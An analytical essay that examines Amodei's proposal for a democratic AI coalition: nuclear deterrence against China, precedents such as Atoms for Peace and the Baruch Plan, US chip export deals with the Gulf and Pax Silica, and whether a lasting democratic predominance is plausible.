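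Military threats often fail because the demands are too large. Phil Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War*, a book about why weak states resist the United States, describes cases where American demands were so severe that conceding them would have endangered the target. A promise of better medicines is unlikely to persuade a government that expects to fall if it concedes.

### A rival with nuclear weapons

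China can threaten nuclear retaliation, which gives it a reason not to yield even if its conventional forces are far weaker. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had at least 600 warheads. If all of them could be launched, and a surprise attack destroyed 95 per cent and missile defences stopped 90 per cent of the rest, three would still land. A coalition might run that risk to save itself from conquest, but surely not to make China give up an AI programme.

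In January 2026, Amodei responds to readers who think that nuclear weapons would protect democracies from an autocracy with powerful AI. He is "not totally sure" that they would. AI might find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. An autocracy might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. He concedes that all this may be impossible but thinks the stakes are too high to assume so. In a footnote, he advises nuclear-armed democracies to make their arsenals more secure, without assuming that this will be enough.

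He doesn't discuss using the same methods against China's arsenal. If they worked, though, the coalition could presumably use them too, and this may be the only way its superiority could force a nuclear-armed rival to yield. He leaves the resulting dilemma open. China can refuse to yield as long as its nuclear arsenal stays secure, but if AI threatens to make that arsenal vulnerable, China has strong reason to spread out its missiles, keep them ready to fire at the first warning, or sabotage the coalition's AI projects before they succeed.

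The idea that technology could expose nuclear arsenals is older than the AI debate. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate weapons and better sensors were already making arsenals easier to destroy. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) explore how AI might add to this vulnerability. The paper comes from OpenAI, but its interviewees include the director of Los Alamos, two of his deputies and a former head of the US nuclear weapons programme.

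They consider what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for decades. Before the last one's first patrol, sensing technology would be 50 years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life. They say AI might do this by picking out a hull's faint magnetic trace from background noise, or by helping discover superconductors that make very sensitive detectors practical at sea. They add that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough in such materials, so Amodei's submarine example is a plausible line of research and not yet a military capability.

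Even a breakthrough in detecting submarines might not help the coalition much. China keeps most of its warheads for land-based missiles, many of which are carried on trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines and France mostly does. If submarines became easy to find, Britain and France would be in more danger than China. To disarm China, the coalition would also need to find nearly all the trucks, and it couldn't rehearse the attack.

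Amodei's own remarks suggest another danger. He notes that a drone swarm attack might fall between conventional and nuclear attacks in severity, so an aggressor might bet that its victim wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. He also worries that two sides might disagree about whether deterrence still works. If the coalition believed it could disarm China and China believed the coalition couldn't, neither would have a reason to back down.

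The nuclear objection applies mainly to threats of conquest. China's missiles can't make anyone sell it chips or admit it to a trade bloc, since nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over either. The objection is therefore much weaker against the June 2026 version of the strategy, which is to contain and outcompete rivals, than against the 2024 version, in which rivals face a militarily superior foe. But the 2026 version also lacks most of the reason to expect that a rival would yield.

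### Superiority and stability

The OpenAI paper uses a scenario with two countries to examine when a bid for military superiority would be stabilising, without endorsing one. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and the country behind can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If AI's military benefits grow gradually, the weaker country does better to wait, because an attack would leave it worse off than falling a little further behind. If the benefits arrive suddenly and are decisive, it has a much stronger reason to strike first. A bid for dominance is therefore most dangerous in the world Amodei expects, where a short lead can bring a large advantage.

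Pruet and colleagues also describe how a modest advantage in computing power could suddenly become a large military one. In their example, one side's AI can plan further ahead than the other's. Rerouting supplies might look sensible for the first six moves but leave an army stranded on the eighth. An AI that plans only six moves ahead would fall into this trap, which an AI planning eight moves ahead would avoid. Each extra step therefore helps the better planner only a little until its traps start to work, and then it helps a lot.

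This kind of advantage might win a war, but it is hard to use as a threat. Compellence requires the rival to recognise that it is beaten, and with AI it might not. Although it can count aircraft carriers, it can't see how many moves ahead a model plans. If the coalition demonstrated a trap, its rival would learn to avoid it. The OpenAI authors expect that important discoveries inside a data centre may be almost impossible to observe from outside, and they consider it difficult to decide when to reveal such capabilities.

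The coalition might also overestimate its own strength. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told the authors that AI's military effect depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared a military that can't absorb it to someone who sits down to a feast with their jaw wired shut. The American advantage in computing power is about sevenfold, and the paper leaves open whether even a tenfold advantage over a rival would produce scientific discoveries decisively faster. The paper also warns of "false stability", a calm that lasts only because governments are too unsure about AI to act.

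Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the whole contest rests on a mistake about what is possible. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he gives each of two powers a payoff of +95 if both aim for a stable defence. If one dominates the other, the winner gets +100 and the loser −100. If both try to dominate, either might win. With a probability p of winning, the average payoff from that contest is

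100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

This exceeds 95 only if p is above 97.5 per cent. So on Drexler's numbers, a power should prefer the race to cooperation only if it is almost certain to win, and a lead of four to seven months doesn't make anyone that certain.

Drexler thinks countries race anyway because they assume that a stable defence is technically impossible. He expects advanced AI to make it possible by designing and mass-producing weapons that can only defend, and by letting each side check what the other has built. He would still pressure a rival, but towards an arrangement that leaves both sides secure. He also prefers what Schelling called warnings to threats, which are promises to punish that the other side may not believe. A warning points out what will happen anyway, such as the risk of destruction that an uncontrolled arms race creates for everybody.

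Drexler differs from Amodei mostly in what he demands of the rival. He asks it to give up its hope of winning but not its independence, and he thinks no state willingly accepts subordination. He invites the rival to apply the same pressure in return. He also argues that when nobody can tell how strong the other side's AI will be, building enough strength to deter looks exactly like building enough to dominate. This point weakens the distinction between deterrence and compellence.

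His payoffs leave out things that matter to both governments. He admits that the small gap between 95 and 100 may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an enemy or recovering "sacred national soil", such as Taiwan, which Beijing claims. They also leave out the fate of people living under an autocracy that has become secure from outside pressure, which is Amodei's main objection to a balance of power. The proposal also depends on defensive weapons and inspection methods that don't exist yet. If they could be built, the coalition could use its lead to press China to accept them, and China could do so without losing its means of defending itself.

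## The offer: trading access to AI for political cooperation

The other half of Amodei's bargain is to offer AI's benefits in exchange for political cooperation. He describes these benefits at length in "Machines of Loving Grace" but says almost nothing about how a coalition would trade them.

### What the coalition could give

Amodei mainly promises better health and economic growth. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. His "dream scenario" for developing economies is growth of 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person from about $2,000 to China's present level in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 grows to about $12,400 in ten years, so reaching China's level would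 take the full ten.

A government might concede a great deal for growth like that. But Amodei thinks everyone should benefit from AI, so withholding medicines would be hard to justify, and other benefits would spread whatever the coalition wanted. He gives the example of mobile phones, which reached most of sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets. That leaves chips and the best models as the main things a coalition could withhold in good conscience.

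| What a country receives | Military use it could make of it | Whether the coalition can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines, seeds and other finished products | Very little | No, but it can stop new deliveries |
| Use of a model over the internet | Some, within limits the provider sets | Yes, almost at once |
| American-run data centres on its soil | Some, and more if it seizes them | Partly |
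| Chips of its own | A great deal, since it chooses which models to run | No, but it can refuse replacements |
| A model's weights | A great deal, if it has the chips | No |

The items at the bottom of the table make governments less dependent on the coalition, so governments will mostly want those, while the coalition has reason to prefer offering the items at the top.

The price is vague. Supporting a "strategy to promote democracy" could mean anything from joining the chip controls to holding elections.

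### Atoms for Peace

Amodei says his offer would be "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give an international agency some of their uranium and other fissile material for civilian use. The shared stockpile stayed small. Instead, Congress changed the law in 1954 to let the United States share civil nuclear technology, and within a few years Washington had agreements with dozens of countries. It trained their scientists, helped pay for research reactors and supplied the fuel. The recipients promised not to use any of this for weapons and generally accepted inspections, which the International Atomic Energy Agency gradually took over after it opened in 1957.

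The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this exchange into a general rule. States without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to let inspectors check all their nuclear material. In return, they got access to civil technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Civil nuclear help is only part of the reason the number stayed lower, and American security guarantees and pressure on allies probably mattered more.

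The help also spread knowledge that some countries used for bombs. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use them peacefully, but the suppliers didn't insist on inspections. The plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from that reactor.

In "Spreading Temptation" (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received civil help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced security threats. He argues that civil help makes a bomb cheaper to build and leaders more confident that they can build it, so they are more tempted to try when a threat appears. Some governments may have sought the help because they already wanted a bomb, which would explain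 part of the pattern.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller, however, found in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes weren't significantly more likely to get the bomb. Such a programme attracts scrutiny, which makes a secret weapons project easier to detect, and a country that depends on foreign fuel and reactors has more to lose from sanctions. The two findings are partly compatible, because help makes a country more able to build weapons while continued dependence on the supplier makes it less willing to. For AI, that favours the upper rows of the table.

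Eisenhower asked for much less than Amodei does. Recipients had to forgo nuclear weapons, but they didn't have to promote democracy. Iran, for example, got a research reactor under the Shah.

### The Baruch Plan

An earlier American proposal is a closer precedent for the offer to China. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, from the uranium mines onwards. Once the system was running, the United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had. No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

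The Soviet Union objected to the order of the steps. It would have to open its territory to inspectors and halt its own bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons, and the Americans would know how to build more even after giving those up. Soviet officials also expected American allies to outvote them in the new authority, where they would have no veto. They proposed banning and destroying all atomic weapons first and agreeing on controls afterwards. The United States refused because it would have been giving up its monopoly in exchange for a promise. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

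Better terms might not have helped. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and may have been determined to finish it whatever anyone offered. Amodei's bargain also offers a much larger reward than Baruch's, which consisted mainly of everyone giving up the same thing. But it has the same problem with the order of steps, because China would have to stop competing before it could know whether the coalition would keep sharing. The United States also had a nuclear monopoly when Baruch made his offer, while its lead in AI is about four to seven months.

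### What Washington has offered since 2025

The Biden administration made the first American attempt to ration AI worldwide with the AI diffusion rule, published in its last week, in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and some twenty others could buy practically none. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states, could import chips with a total processing performance of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that matched American security standards and export controls could double its limit, and companies that passed a security review could go well beyond that limit.

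That doubling clause is probably the closest any government has come to writing Amodei's exchange into law, though it required help with export controls and nothing related to democracy. Anthropic supported the rule and suggested letting middle-group countries with secure data centres buy more chips. But the rule annoyed governments that Washington needed as partners, including Poland, a NATO member. The European Commission complained that it treated some EU countries worse than others.

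The Trump administration said in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that nobody had enforced the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the withdrawal also removed a control on exporting model weights, so the US government now mainly rations chips.

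OpenAI started its own programme, OpenAI for Countries, in the same month that the administration abandoned the diffusion rule. The company offered to help governments build data centres in their own countries and to adapt ChatGPT to local needs. Partner governments would share the cost and also invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States. OpenAI described the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", though its first partner, the United Arab Emirates, is a federation of hereditary monarchies.

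The Gulf has since received the most generous offers. In 2025 Washington let Saudi Arabia and the UAE buy up to 35,000 advanced chips each, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). In July 2026 it let two Emirati companies, G42 and its cloud business Core42, buy them without a licence. OpenAI and several partners are building a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, and in November the state oil company ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's models to plan its production (UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

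Qatar followed with a deal on 23 November. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the deal allows exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for AI.) QAI, a state company, may have 100,000 of them, and the rest are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies. The department doesn't specify the chip models, but if each chip is as powerful as two H100s, the total is 600,000 H100 equivalents. Qatar has about 3 million people, and this total is 20 to 30 per cent of what all of China is thought to have.

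The American AI Exports Program has a wider reach. President Trump ordered it in July 2025 and the Commerce Department launched it that October, as Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* recounts. Groups of companies put together complete packages for foreign buyers, with hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the terms:

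- American content should normally make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware by value.
- Firms from China and other "countries of concern" can't be members, subcontractors or local partners.
- No package may include an open-weight model from such a firm.
- A foreign company can supply the main hardware or the AI model in exceptional cases, but only in its home country.

Companies submitted 78 applications, and in November 2026 the department chose 33 groups. These are led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The government will promote the groups' packages abroad and may speed up their export licences, but it guarantees neither licences nor financing. The programme sets no political conditions for buyers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix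 the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use it for economic statecraft and not merely approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. An offer of chips in exchange for political cooperation does require this, because a country that would have got the chips anyway has no obligation to cooperate in return.

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a coalition. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Taiwan, which makes most of the leading chips, had only guest status at the start, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The European Union joined in June 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries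 had signed a separate statement on AI.

In that statement, governments commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI (MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026)). The political cooperation Washington has asked for therefore includes lighter regulation, whereas the coalition Amodei proposed in June 2026 would coordinate rules on AI's dangers.

Ten members went further on 15 November and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, promised to work together to protect both, and resolved to set up working groups. The declaration does not give anyone a right to chips or models. Singapore signed it days before the November rule on rented chips began requiring licences for exports to Singapore. The rule exempts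 American companies there if they report what they import.

Joining can also provoke opposition at home. The Philippines plans a 4,000-acre industrial centre as part of Pax Silica but hadn't signed by mid-November. Critics say the first site threatens farming and fishing communities, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026).

### Civil help with military uses

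Nuclear inspectors can check a civil programme because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which can be measured. General-purpose AI has no comparable military ingredient to measure. A model that plans vaccine deliveries can also plan an army's supplies, and one that finds security flaws in a hospital's software can find them in an enemy's. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives much the same reason for restricting chips, whose possible uses it says include better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

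Defenders of the offer can reply that the coalition needn't hand anything over. If a country uses a model that runs on the coalition's computers, the provider can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer who breaks the terms. Inspectors in the 1950s could not cut off access this way. Putting two-thirds of Qatar's chips in American-run data centres follows similar logic.

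Hosted access reduces the danger, though a provider often can't tell a military logistics question from a civilian one. Data centres on foreign soil are less secure. In January 2026 Amodei acknowledged that a government could seize data centres in its territory and use the AI inside them, although this worried him less than China's own AI. Data centres abroad are also exposed to attack. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that two Amazon facilities in the UAE were hit in March, during the war with Iran, and that Amazon can't restore some of what customers stored there.

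The ability to withdraw access also makes the offer less attractive. G42 and Core42 lose their licence-free status on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or Washington renews its approval. Nobody seems to know what becoming American would involve, and export-control experts told EnterpriseAM for *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a clause. The clause gives Washington leverage over Abu Dhabi, but it also gives other governments a reason to look for a supplier that can't withdraw their access.

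### Free models from China

China's open-weight models are the obvious alternative. They are usually free, and nobody can take them back or demand political support in return. They trail the best American models by a few months, so the coalition can offer countries only slightly earlier access to comparable AI.

Amodei's growth scenario gives a rough idea of what early access is worth. Suppose a poor country that accepts the offer starts growing at 20 per cent a year at once. A country that refuses grows at 5 per cent until equally good free models arrive, and then at 20 per cent too. From then on the second country is poorer than the first by

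1 − (1.05 / 1.20)^(delay in years)

A country that refuses the offer ends up 4 per cent poorer with a delay of four months and 33 per cent poorer with a delay of three years. Few governments would change their foreign policy to avoid a 4 per cent loss, so the offer depends on the lead almost as much as military superiority does.

This calculation leaves out chips, which favour the coalition. A downloaded model still needs hardware, and China can't make enough for itself, let alone export on the American scale. A country that wants to run millions of copies will have to deal with Washington for some years. But it can still download Chinese models and run them on American chips, because the exports programme's ban on Chinese models applies only to what the American companies sell.

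Chinese models have weaknesses too. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than American ones and repeated more of the Chinese government's claims. American testers have an interest in that conclusion, but a foreign ministry would be wise to check the findings.

Since July 2025, the White House has instead favoured encouraging American companies to publish strong open-weight models. That might well win users back from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but it wouldn't help Amodei's bargain, because a model that anyone can download, including the Chinese army, can't be offered as a reward for political cooperation.

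The Chinese government also offers developing countries cooperation on AI, so those that turn down Washington's offer don't have to go without the technology.

### Partners that aren't democracies

Qatar and the UAE allow no political parties, and both signed the San Francisco Declaration, which mentions sovereignty, security and prosperity but not democracy or human rights. The published conditions on Qatar's chips cover who the customers are and who can access the chips, physically or remotely. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department justified the UAE's new status partly by its help against Iran. Meanwhile, Brazil and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections, now need a licence for chips that the Emirati company G42 can import freely. The rule's stated concern is smuggling, and it makes the same exception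 for American companies in Brazil and Indonesia as in Singapore, but it is hard to see a strategy to promote democracy in this.

One can defend these deals as ordinary alliance politics. The Gulf has cheap energy, land and a lot of money, and if American companies didn't build there, Chinese ones might. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships under American protection for decades before they became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s. But Saudi Arabia has had American protection for longer and is still an absolute monarchy, so protection alone isn't enough to make a country democratic.

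The Hoover Institution's plan for three circles of cooperation offers a more careful way to include such partners. A Gulf monarchy could stay in an outer circle and host data centres without sharing military AI or having a say in the coalition's defence. The plan doesn't settle what conditions a country must meet to move inwards. If those conditions had nothing to do with how a country treats its own people, the circles would protect the coalition's secrets without promoting democracy.

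Amodei's June 2026 terms would require members to reject AI-powered repression. None of the American deals with the Gulf is known to contain such a condition. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has also had to compromise. In a memo to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025, he wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East, but he was preparing to accept investment from the region. In February 2026 Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI fund, MGX, co-led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic, according to EnterpriseAM.

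## The intended end state: lasting predominance of democracies

If enough countries accepted the coalition's offer and the last rivals gave up, democracies would have the upper hand for a very long time. Amodei calls this outcome an "eternal 1991" and thinks it would realise the dreams of the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama. He hopes for it but does not predict it, writing in the same part of his 2024 essay that the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely".

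### What happened in 1991

In early 1991, an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. In July the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, dissolved. In August hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The Soviet republics broke away, and Mikhail Gorbachev resigned as Soviet president on 25 December, leaving the United States without a rival of comparable strength.

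The Soviet Union collapsed while it still had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads, and no stronger enemy had given it an ultimatum. Its economy was failing, its republics wanted independence, and Gorbachev had loosened the party's control. Historians disagree about how much the arms race with the United States contributed. So 1991 is an example of the world Amodei hopes for, but that world didn't come about through the strategy he proposes. 1991 is also a poor slogan for an offer to Beijing, because another ruling Communist party lost power that year.

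Two years earlier, Fukuyama's *The End of History?* (1989) had argued that humanity's ideological evolution might be ending, with Western liberal democracy as the final form of government. He didn't mean that wars and other events would stop. The Los Angeles Times' *Does Democratic Wave Signal History's End?* explained the following year that he thought fascism and Marxism had failed and no other ideology was ready to challenge liberalism. RAND, where he had been an analyst, also published the argument as *Have we reached the end of history?* (1989), whose summary adds that liberalism had so far won mainly in the realm of ideas.

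Fukuyama's 1992 book, *The End of History and the Last Man*, gives two reasons why history might move toward democracy. Modern science and industry reward market economies, and people want others to recognise them as equals, which only democracy offers to everyone. He also worried that citizens who had peace and prosperity might grow bored and start fighting again. In 2002 he conceded that he couldn't refute one objection, that history can't end while science continues, because new technology keeps changing what politics has to deal with. This objection is a problem for Amodei, who hopes to reach the end of history through AI, a technology he expects to be extremely disruptive.

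Amodei accepts that Fukuyama's prediction hasn't come true, and he calls the historical trend from economic development to democracy "very loose". This time, he expects democracies to withhold their most important technology from rivals instead of trading it freely. He also thinks better mental health and education would weaken support for authoritarian leaders, and dissidents would have an AI more skilled than Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia. AI could also make courts more impartial and help people get the public services they are entitled to, so other countries would want to copy democracy. He admits that these last ideas are vague and may be "unrealistically utopian".

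Amodei is less consistent about where history is heading. He doubts that AI will favour democracy by itself, but he writes in the essay's conclusion that simple intuitions about fairness and autonomy eventually lead to democracy, and that humanity was already moving that way "at least as a statistical tendency". The strategy makes more sense if his doubt is right, because the coalition could wait if history were moving towards democracy anyway.

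In an eternal 1991, democracies stay the strongest powers, more countries become democratic, and the arrangement lasts. One of these can be true without the others. During the Cold War, for example, the strongest alliance was mostly democratic, but most countries were not democracies.

### What being strongest achieved

Democracies had the upper hand in the 1990s, but that didn't let them control world events. The United States withdrew from Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in one battle, and did little about Russia's war in Chechnya. It couldn't stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. Other countries brought the Kyoto Protocol on climate change into force without the United States. Later, it spent 20 years fighting a much weaker enemy in Afghanistan, but the Taliban returned to power.

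American leaders usually had the means to do more in these cases but didn't think the goal was worth the sacrifice. Powerful AI might reduce that sacrifice, since a country that fights with drones loses fewer soldiers. A coalition with such weapons could promote democracy more forcefully than the United States did in the 1990s, and other countries would have more reason to fear it.

### How long one power can stay on top

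The columnist Charles Krauthammer gave the period its name in "The Unipolar Moment", a *Foreign Affairs* essay published around the start of 1991. He wanted the United States to set the rules of world order and enforce them. He called it a moment because he expected other powers to match American power in perhaps a generation.

Many scholars thought American predominance would end sooner, since states often band together against the strongest one. In "The Stability of a Unipolar World" (1999), the political scientist William Wohlforth argued that the American lead was too large for this, because it spanned economic, military and technological power all at once. The United States was also an ocean away from the other major powers, so any country that tried to match it would alarm its own neighbours first. Wohlforth concluded that the great powers had no reason to fight over first place and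 that the arrangement could last for decades.

Wohlforth was right that no major alliance would form against the United States, and several of China's neighbours have moved closer to Washington as China has grown. But a single country, China, grew enormously, largely through trade with the United States. At market exchange rates, its economy was about 6 per cent of the size of America's in 1991, about three-quarters in 2021 and about two-thirds in 2024. Wohlforth and his colleague Stephen Brooks still maintained in 2023 that the world was unipolar, though less so than before. Even if they are right, this is a weaker predominance than Amodei wants.

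In "Unrest Assured" (2011), Nuno Monteiro disputed the idea that unipolarity is peaceful, arguing that it makes wars between the leading state and defiant minor powers more likely. A minor power that resists the leader has no rival great power to protect it, so it has a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons, and the leader has a reason to attack before it gets them. If the leader withdraws instead, other states fight among themselves. By his count, the first two decades of unipolarity made up less than 10 per cent of American history but more than 25 per cent of the country's time at war.

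That count can't show that unipolarity caused the wars, since the attacks of September 2001 and one president's decision to invade Iraq explain much of it. But Monteiro's argument fits the entente strategy uncomfortably well, because the strategy would deliberately isolate the last holdouts. They would be in the position of the defiant minor powers he describes, and some would already have nuclear weapons.

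John Ikenberry is more hopeful that a leading state can keep its position. In *After Victory* (2001), he compared what the winners did after the wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. He argued that a state that has just won is unusually strong but knows its advantage will fade, and that it can make the advantage last longer by setting up institutions that also restrain it. Weaker states go along because the rules make the leader less likely to dominate or abandon them. They can also trust a democracy's promises more because they can see how it makes decisions. The United States did this after 1945 with NATO and the international financial institutions.

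The coalition that Amodei described in June 2026 has some of these features, such as mutual defence and common standards. But the standards mainly cover how members treat their own people and manage AI's dangers. They do little to reassure countries outside the coalition, and the restraint Ikenberry describes would matter most to those countries.

"Eternal" is also a very demanding word. Suppose an order has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year. Its chance of lasting a century is

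0.99^100 = 37%

For the order to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, its risk of ending in any given year would have to be about 0.1 per cent. The order of 1991 had a far higher risk.

### Whether the world became more democratic

The most detailed figures come from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which asks thousands of experts to assess countries. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections and limits on the government, such as independent courts. The latest scores, for 2025, appear in *Democracy Report 2026* by Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026). (This Altman is David Altman, a political scientist.) How bad the scores look depends on how much weight each country gets.

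| How the average weights countries | Peak | Fall since the peak | Year with a similar level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | None in the past 50 years |

The average country is probably still a little more democratic than in 1991, but the average person seems to live under a less democratic government. The average weighted by economic output, which comes closest to measuring democracies' share of world power, is clearly lower than in 1991. It fell because China's economy grew and some large democracies became less democratic.

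Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies. The number of democracies rose from 36 in 1975 to a peak of 95 in 2016. The share of people living in autocracies rose from 50 per cent in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025, and only 7 per cent now live in liberal democracies, the category with the strongest limits on government. Democracy is declining in 44 countries and improving in 18.

These numbers depend heavily on a few judgements. India has about 18 per cent of the world's people, and V-Dem classifies it as an autocracy that holds elections, a label the Indian government rejects. That one classification accounts for most of the 24-point rise. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that indicators less dependent on expert opinion, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, show little global decline. According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's former director,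 Staffan Lindberg, also notes that the present decline is much slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent. Still, the figures do not show Fukuyama's hopes being realised.

The United States is the most troubling case for the strategy. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years, though they find that its elections have held up so far. They estimate that its level of democracy has fallen back to where it was in 1965. In a single year, the share of people in Western Europe and North America who live in liberal democracies fell from 82 to 42 per cent, mostly because the United States was reclassified. A coalition that relies on American chips and military power can't easily continue without the United States if it stops being democratic.

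There is better evidence that victories by democratic powers help democracy spread. In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky found that sudden shifts in power among the great powers produced waves of new governments modelled on the winners. Democracy spread after both world wars and after the Soviet collapse. Fascism spread in the 1930s, when Germany recovered while the democracies were in a depression. But each democratic wave partly reversed, because some of the new democracies lacked the conditions to stay democratic. A coalition victory through AI might therefore start another democratic wave, but some of the new democracies would probably not last.

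### What AI could change

Weaker countries usually catch up because they can copy what the leader had to invent, and because ideas and skilled people cross borders. A lead in AI might escape this pattern if AI systems improved themselves faster than anyone could copy them and chip controls kept followers from running what they did copy. Amodei suggests that powerful AI could bring sustained economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year. Suppose that the coalition's economy grows by 20 per cent a year and an excluded country's by 5 per cent. After ten years, the ratio between the two has increased by a factor of

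(1.20 / 1.05)^10 = 3.8

That would restore something like the predominance of the 1990s. But if the excluded country gets equally good AI after 11 months and then grows just as fast, the ratio increases by only 13 per cent and stays there. The current lead is at most about 11 months, so for years the coalition would need the self-reinforcing process to work and its controls to remain effective.

A permanent lead would also undermine the bargain Ikenberry describes, in which the leading state accepts rules because it expects to be weaker one day and wants them to protect it then. A coalition that never expected to weaken would have much less reason to restrain itself.

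AI could equally make autocracies last. Amodei points out that dictators need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. AI systems might have no such limits. The Soviet coup of August 1991 supports his worry, since it failed partly because officers wouldn't attack. If the plotters had commanded obedient drones, Gorbachev's democratic rivals might not have survived. Powerful AI might therefore lead to fewer collapses like the Soviet one, which Amodei wants to make permanent.

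This worry led Amodei to suggest in January 2026 that people might no longer be able to accept autocracy after powerful AI, just as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. The comparison doesn't really fit. Feudal societies lost out because industrial ones were richer and stronger, but Amodei fears that AI-enabled autocracy would work too well to disappear that way, so someone would have to remove it. A coalition that took this position literally would be committed to changing the governments of the world's 92 autocracies, which rule three-quarters of humanity and include some of its partners in the Gulf. But the coalition he proposed five months later would try to contain repressive governments that refused to join, which suggests he hasn't adopted the idea as a plan.

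### Objections to a permanent order

Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, a generally admiring response to Amodei from January 2025, calls his geopolitical plan "woefully under-specified". It asks how quickly superintelligence would produce military superiority, given that someone would still have to build the weapons and the Pentagon would still have to buy them. It also asks how China and every other country would react to an explicit plan for lasting American hegemony, and whether pursuing one might itself start a war. It doubts that having the best models is enough, since others soon replicate them. On this view, the United States would need institutions that can use AI well, and a country with plenty of intelligence but dysfunctional institutions might not remain a superpower for long.

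The worry about war has support in power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski developed in the 1950s. He thought war was most likely when a dissatisfied challenger had nearly caught up with the leader. His theory supports the end state, because a very large lead should keep the peace, but it gives much less support to the attempt to get there. China is already close to the United States, and a coalition that set out to pull away would give Beijing reason to expect that its position was about to get permanently worse.

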